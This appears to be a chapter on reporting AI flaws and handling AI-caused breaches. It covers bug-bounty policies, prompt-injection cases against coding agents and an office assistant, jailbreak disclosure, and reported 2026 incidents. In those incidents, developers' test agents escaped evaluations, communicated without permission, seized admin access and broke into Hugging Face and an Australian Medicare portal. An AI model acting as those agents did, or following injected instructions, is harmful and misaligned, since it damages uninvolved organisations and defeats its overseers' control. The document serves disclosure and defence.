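The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, which seems to be one divided by six instead of seven. More importantly, the percentages cover only the few policies that took a position on each flaw. The 71% for prompt injection is ten mentions out of 14, so fewer than 4% of the 264 vendors explicitly said they wanted such reports.

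A company may still accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company had repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Piao and colleagues also had no access to ten private programmes. They took their sample from product lists by the research firm Gartner, which favour established vendors, and followed policy changes only until August 2025. Smaller companies that build on somebody else's model, such as the office assistant's maker, may well have done less, as their preliminary check of such companies suggested.

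Vendors gave reasons for turning reports away. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI said that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because developers can't fix them directly, one at a time.

The table shows that companies are more willing to accept a flaw when the researcher describes what an attacker gains than when she names the technique. She should therefore title her report "A stranger can obtain a customer's documents" and explain the prompt injection later in it.

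The same bias works against people who report flaws that need no attacker. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. The 41% probably overstates these problems' share of all incidents, because journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a stolen credential. Vendors are still clearly reluctant to accept such reports. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors that exclude these problems from bounties should at least track them through a separate channel.

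### Reproducing a result that varies

A conventional bug usually appears whenever somebody repeats the right steps, but the office assistant's leak appeared in only 3% of attempts. An engineer who tries the researcher's invitation 20 times will more likely than not see no leak, and may close a correct report. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, the engineer needs 99 attempts, the smallest n for which 1 − 0.97^n is at least 0.95, assuming the attempts are independent.

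Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's output state how often the problem occurs, so that the engineer would know how many attempts to make. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that instead gave poor reproducibility as a reason for rejecting reports of AI flaws, including Meta, which excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Applied strictly, Meta's rule would exclude the office assistant's leak.

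Companies do have reason to want convincing reports. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is about three times as long, as people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Staff reading all this may give up on a report after a few failed attempts to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI has started paying more for good reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. For the calendar leak, the demonstration would have to include a measured success rate that counts every failed attempt.

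Identifying the model's version is also difficult. Developers told Longpre and colleagues during the work on *FLARE-AI* that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, because the same model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The researcher testing the office assistant may not even know the name, but she can record the exact time of each attempt. If the software company still has its logs, it can match those times with the entries and find which model, prompt and connector were running.

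### One report for several companies

If the researcher's planted text also works on rival assistants, she has to find each maker's form and report the flaw again. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes a shared system for such "transferable" flaws. Researchers would use a standard report listing the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Developers would let researchers stay anonymous while exchanging messages with them, and would pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

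A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the data providers, model developers, hosts and application developers concerned. It would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and help with requests for more time. As Longpre and Appel acknowledge, its staff would struggle to identify everyone affected, because companies often don't reveal whose model is inside a product. Inventories that name the main model would make this easier.

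*FLARE-AI* has since introduced a tool that does some of this work. The paper compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. It also draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main AI developers. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to act on.

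FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. People with such material receive guidance on which authorities to contact and go no further. Everyone else sees only the questions that apply to them. The tool then produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases should get it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

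Its makers released it in July 2026, and it sends reports into CERT/CC's coordination process. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which reports these details, also describes it as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. Several organisations have promised to accept its reports, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads more people to report flaws or companies to deal with them faster. They have not yet extended it to flaws that spread through a supply chain, so the office assistant's researcher would still have to work out for herself who else uses the connector.

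### What to publish and what to hold back

Deployers can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. The firm with 500 staff could switch off outside mail, but it has no reason to until somebody warns it. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* goes further, arguing that researchers should report mistakes in an agent's design privately but share successful prompts openly, as security teams do with malware. It argues that blocking one reported prompt creates only an illusion of security, because someone will soon find another.

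The comparison with malware is imperfect because security teams can share a malicious file's hash instead of the file. An attacker can reword a prompt in seconds so that its hash no longer matches, so defenders would have to share the text of the working prompt.

The main reason to withhold details of a flaw that nobody can fully fix is that attackers may be able to use them for years. With an ordinary bug, published details become less useful to attackers as customers install the patch. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks accounts for the effect of publication. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the model hasn't changed.

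The information a firm needs to protect itself is often different from the information that would help an attacker. The firm needs to know that a stranger's invitation can extract documents and that turning off outside mail prevents this. It doesn't need the wording of the invitation, which would help an attacker. Leaving the wording out of the warning reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a skilled attacker might reconstruct the wording from what the warning does say.

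It also matters whether the recipients of a warning can act on it. A customer can disconnect the office assistant from a folder, but nobody outside the AI company can block a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Publishing the details of that jailbreak therefore helps attackers and protects hardly anyone. The public still has an interest in knowing that it exists and how long the developer took to stop it.

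Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that could soon cause concrete harm and can feasibly be fixed. These include universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, but the policy puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The office assistant's leak would qualify for advance notice because the software company can fix it by changing the assistant's harness.

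### Three bounties and no advisories

In 2025 and 2026, three large companies paid for reports of serious flaws in their coding agents but issued no security advisories. The researcher Aonan Guan had found that strangers could hijack agents running on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when someone proposes a change to a project or reports a bug. In one example, an attacker wrote instructions in the title of a proposed change, and Anthropic's agent ran them and posted the project's credentials in a public comment.

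Guan first found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to confirm similar attacks on Google's and GitHub's agents. The table combines the accounts in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026).

| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
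| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First said it could not reproduce the flaw, then called it a known architectural limitation |

None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that without a CVE, customers' scanners won't flag the problem. None of the three accounts names a victim of these flaws.

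The companies did have some reason for caution, because their repairs were partial and a full description could have helped attackers. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle and would only need different wording, although he hadn't attempted a complete bypass.

But a useful warning didn't require one. Anthropic had already written in its documentation that the agent "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. It had also told projects to require approval before the agent ran on work from outside contributors. The advice was good, and new users would see it when they installed the agent, but existing users had little reason to reread the instructions. An advisory repeating it would have reached many more of them and given attackers almost no new information.

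The attacks became public anyway when Guan published them in April 2026, about six months after his first report to Anthropic. Customers learned about them from a researcher and the press instead of from their suppliers. The companies may have thought an advisory was pointless without a fully repaired version to recommend, but none of them answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are unknown. On the evidence available, they should have published the workaround when they paid the bounty.

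Google's main bounty programme will automatically disclose reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000, once at least 30 days have passed since the repair. The reward for the Gemini flaw was far below that threshold. Because Google sets the rewards, its view of a flaw's severity will also determine whether the report is disclosed automatically, and reports of flaws it never repairs won't be. However, Google has always allowed researchers to publish in coordination with it, and it hopes other companies will adopt a similar policy for all rewarded reports.

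Under a change OpenAI announced in November 2026, researchers can earn a base bounty of up to $30,000 for reporting a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security. These bounties should attract more researchers than a $100 payment, but they don't by themselves ensure that customers are warned about a flaw.

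### Reporting jailbreaks

People who find jailbreaks have fewer places to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

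The alternatives could be poor. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let a user complain about one answer but not describe the method that produced it.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from discussing their findings without permission. In Anthropic's programme, this restriction also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic grades submissions at its own discretion using an internal rubric. It isn't clear whether participants may warn another developer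 whose model has the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, preferably with an independent appeal.
- Accept reports all year and on a wide range of harms.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and defences with one another.

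Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. It would also pay researchers with money from the developers.

Under their version of the NDA, researchers could say that a jailbreak existed and roughly how it worked once the developer had fixed it or a set period had passed. The prompt itself would stay private, which deals well with the danger of others copying it. Researchers could also disclose a jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix, since the period would end regardless. Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

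The clearinghouse is harder to judge. Independent grading would remove a developer's temptation to play down its own flaws, but the clearinghouse would depend on those developers for money and cooperation. It would also hold many of the most dangerous prompts. Both authors have an interest in the outcome, one as a researcher who submits jailbreaks and the other as head of an organisation that tests models. The four immediate changes don't have these drawbacks, and developers could make them without founding a new organisation.

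Anthropic has adopted several of them for one type of harm. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 takes reports from anyone, without an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers at any time. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and Anthropic hasn't opened an equivalent channel for chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

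That dispute also showed why developers and governments need a common measure of severity. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic's draft scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that lets attackers do nothing they couldn't already do with existing tools, however easily it gets past the safeguards. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its conclusion would be more credible if an independent evaluator had reached it.

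The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a scale for all developers to use in rating jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 and advises against relying on the first version in the meantime.

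The Forum has also arranged an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members actually share. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### Warning the office assistant's customers

The researcher's report on the calendar leak concerns several organisations, and each needs different information.

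| Who | What the software company should tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Progress, a chance to test the repair and a publication date | Throughout |
| Model developer | The planted text, the success rate and the model version | As soon as staff reproduce the leak |
| Connector's maker | That invitations reach the model without the sender's address | As soon as staff reproduce the leak |
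| Customer firms | What a stranger's invitation can do, how to turn off outside mail and what to look for in old messages | As soon as staff reproduce the leak |
| Makers of similar assistants | The design mistake, through a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Before publication |
| Everyone else | A CVE with the affected versions, the success rate and the repair | Once the repair is running |

The software company should warn its customers before the repair is ready, because they can protect themselves without it. The notice will go to hundreds of firms, and the company should assume that an attacker will see it, so it should leave out the wording of the invitation. If the law also requires a report of the flaw, the company has to make that separately.

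Customers have nothing to install, so the company can publish soon after the repair. The researcher can then describe her method in general terms. If the company stops answering her, she can take the report to CERT/CC, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

The company has even less reason to delay a warning about misdirected minutes. A full description gives an attacker very little to exploit, and employees can start checking addresses the same day.

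## Responding when an AI system has caused a breach

Even if the software company has repaired the office assistant well, a stranger's invitation might still make it email out a confidential document. The company would then have to handle an incident as well as a vulnerability. It would have to stop the leak and warn the firm with 500 staff before fully understanding what happened.

### The order of work

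For the office assistant, the response would go roughly in this order:

1. Stop the system. The software company blocks outgoing mail for all its customers, because other calendars may contain the same invitation, and cancels any credentials the attacker could have obtained.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the invitation and the sent messages, and record the model version, prompt and permissions in force. They do this before anyone rebuilds a server or an automatic schedule deletes old files.
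3. Establish whose system acted. The logs should show whether the assistant or an employee sent the document.
4. Notify those harmed and the authorities. The firm needs to know which documents left and where they went, and the law may set a deadline.
5. Repair the flaw, and test the repair before turning mail back on.
6. Publish an account that other companies can learn from.
7. Change the practice that let the flaw through, for example by adding the attack to the tests for every new version.

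The steps overlap. The software company should send a short warning as soon as it sees that a document has leaked, and follow with the details, because if the document contained a password, the firm can change it within minutes of hearing about the leak. The same order applies if the assistant sent meeting minutes to the wrong client without any attack, though in that case the firm can simply ask the client to delete them.

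### When the developer's own agent is the intruder

In several cases in 2026, AI developers were testing their agents when the agents broke into other organisations' systems. The developers hadn't intended these intrusions, and the victims had never chosen to use the agents.

The firm with 500 staff chose the office assistant, has a contract with its maker and can switch the assistant off. A victim of a test agent can block the connections it notices, but only the agent's operator can shut the agent down. The victim may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone which company runs it.

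The developer has most of the evidence, including logs of the agent's commands and often the agent's written reasoning. The developer can search those logs for other victims, which no single victim can do. But it has an interest in describing the breach favourably, so the victim's records are an important check on the developer's account.

### Two investigations of one breach

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

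Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. It closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but said the model behind it was unknown. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

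Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

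On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its breach, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the case. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what the preserved files meant.

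OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". In an update dated July 28, it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections like this are good practice because they preserve a record of what a company knew at each stage, and that silently changing the claims would be the real failure.

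#### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to act sooner, which OpenAI describes in its technical report of August 26. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

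After a second alert on July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's outside developer about the vulnerability. This was a sound response to a compromised server, but OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised how significant the agents' communication with one another was.

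IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a fair case in its title, although the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI itself accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 UTC on July 19, five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the prototype's family of models, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. A company can't stop a model quickly unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

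### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case began earlier but came to light later. On June 19 Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, some of them not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

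Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by August 12, during a review of old agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face breach. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

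The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's security staff saw it about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on September 19, and the public on September 24.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to give notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

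OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a provisional notice in August. There is some case for checking first, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs. But the name of the portal, the date and a warning that an agent had got in would have been enough for Services Australia to check its logs and consider taking the portal offline.

The agency's delay was shorter but avoidable. The portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived, partly because nobody read the email at first. A phone call to the agency's security team, with the email as a written record, would probably have shortened the delay. Services Australia had also missed the intrusion itself, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government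 systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

On September 18, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. His staff were still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, which was a good reason for a short delay. An open-ended veto would be harder to justify, because the portal was already offline and publication could have prompted other organisations to search their own logs for similar intrusions.

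### Detection, notice and publication

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

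Two further cases, one with a Google model and one with a Meta model, involved Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for developers. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May.

The table uses Australian dates for Medicare. "Not stated" means that the accounts cited give no date.

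| Case | Intrusion | Detection | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face: week of July 13, exact day not stated; OpenAI: July 19, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 20 | Hugging Face: July 16; OpenAI: July 21 |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, exact day not stated | September 10 | September 24, by the government |
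| Anthropic and three organisations | From April, exact days not stated | Not stated | Not stated | July 30 |
| Google and three companies | May, exact day not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare case and the three Claude cases by searching old records, so the number of known cases depends heavily on how thoroughly developers search. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report and might wrongly look safer. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

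### Laboratories and their testing contractors

When a developer runs its own test, the developer is clearly responsible for the result. OpenAI configured the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, monitored it and notified the victim. Dubach notes that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate, so the Hugging Face case can't show how a laboratory and a contractor should share responsibility.

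bzh.life's brief account of the Google case omits important facts. It doesn't identify who configured the test, who was monitoring it or who told the three companies, and it quotes neither Google nor Irregular. It also calls the intrusion the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, which is doubtful because Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations date back to April.

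Irregular's involvement alone doesn't make it responsible for either the Google or the Meta case. These are the facts that would help to decide:

| What to establish | Points to the laboratory | Points to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Who configured the test | It asked for internet access, or didn't mention that it had switched off the model's safeguards | It left a connection open that both sides had agreed to close, or entered a real company's address as a target |
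| Who watched the test | It received the alerts or the model's reasoning and didn't act | It could see traffic leaving the test and didn't stop it |
| Who told the victim | It learned of the breach and waited | It learned of the breach and told only the laboratory |

More than one party could be responsible for a breach. Suppose a contractor mistakenly leaves a test connected to the internet, and the laboratory sees the model discussing a real company but assumes the company is part of the exercise. The contractor made the first error, but either party could have prevented the breach.

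The victim shouldn't have to wait while the laboratory and the contractor settle this. They can agree before the test that either may stop it, that both will keep their logs, and that whoever first learns of an intrusion will tell the victim at once. The contract's confidentiality clause also needs an exception for such warnings. Otherwise a contractor that discovers a breach may need its client's permission to warn the victim, and the client may be reluctant to give it.

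### What the companies changed

After the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI is expanding its incident plan with a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer did not intend. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to pause work, notify outsiders or restart a system. This addresses a weakness seen on June 27, when on-call staff judged the alert without a clear rule for this kind of event. OpenAI was still developing the procedure when it published the technical report, so the report doesn't show whether the procedure works.

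The plan provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no deadline. According to press reports that an Australian ministerial aide quoted in an email, OpenAI has separately said it will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Those deadlines are for telling the public, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. The Medicare case shows the need for a separate deadline for telling the victim.

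OpenAI apologised to Australians on September 29 and promised a task force there to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Services Australia's minister has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected government platform.

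### Outside reviews and official findings

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, and they published a 91-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their analysis to July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but not the June 27 decision, the July 5 response or the notice to Hugging Face. The public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. An independent review of an incident response should cover the period from the first alert until the last victim has been notified.

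Australia's government commissioned its own rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10. It did not release the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but without the report, outsiders can't see what the reviewers concluded about OpenAI or the agencies that missed the intrusion.

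Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three recommendations for the government. The first is to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. The second is to explore legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses promptly. The third is to consider a criminal offence for a company that develops a model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

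These are still proposals. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties.

Nobody has officially decided whether the Medicare intrusion broke existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. So the lack of an investigation doesn't establish that the intrusion was legal. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked him about it.

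The protection for near-miss reports could matter as much as the penalties. OpenAI's alert of July 5 concerned its own systems and came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's. A company is more likely to report such an event if the report can't easily become evidence against it. But too much protection would let a company escape the consequences of ignoring its own warnings, so the law would need to protect reporting without excusing what the company did before or afterwards.

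A reporting deadline would also have a limited effect, because it can start only when somebody notices the breach. If a rule had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the Medicare intrusion on August 12, the agency would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12, when neither organisation knew about the intrusion.
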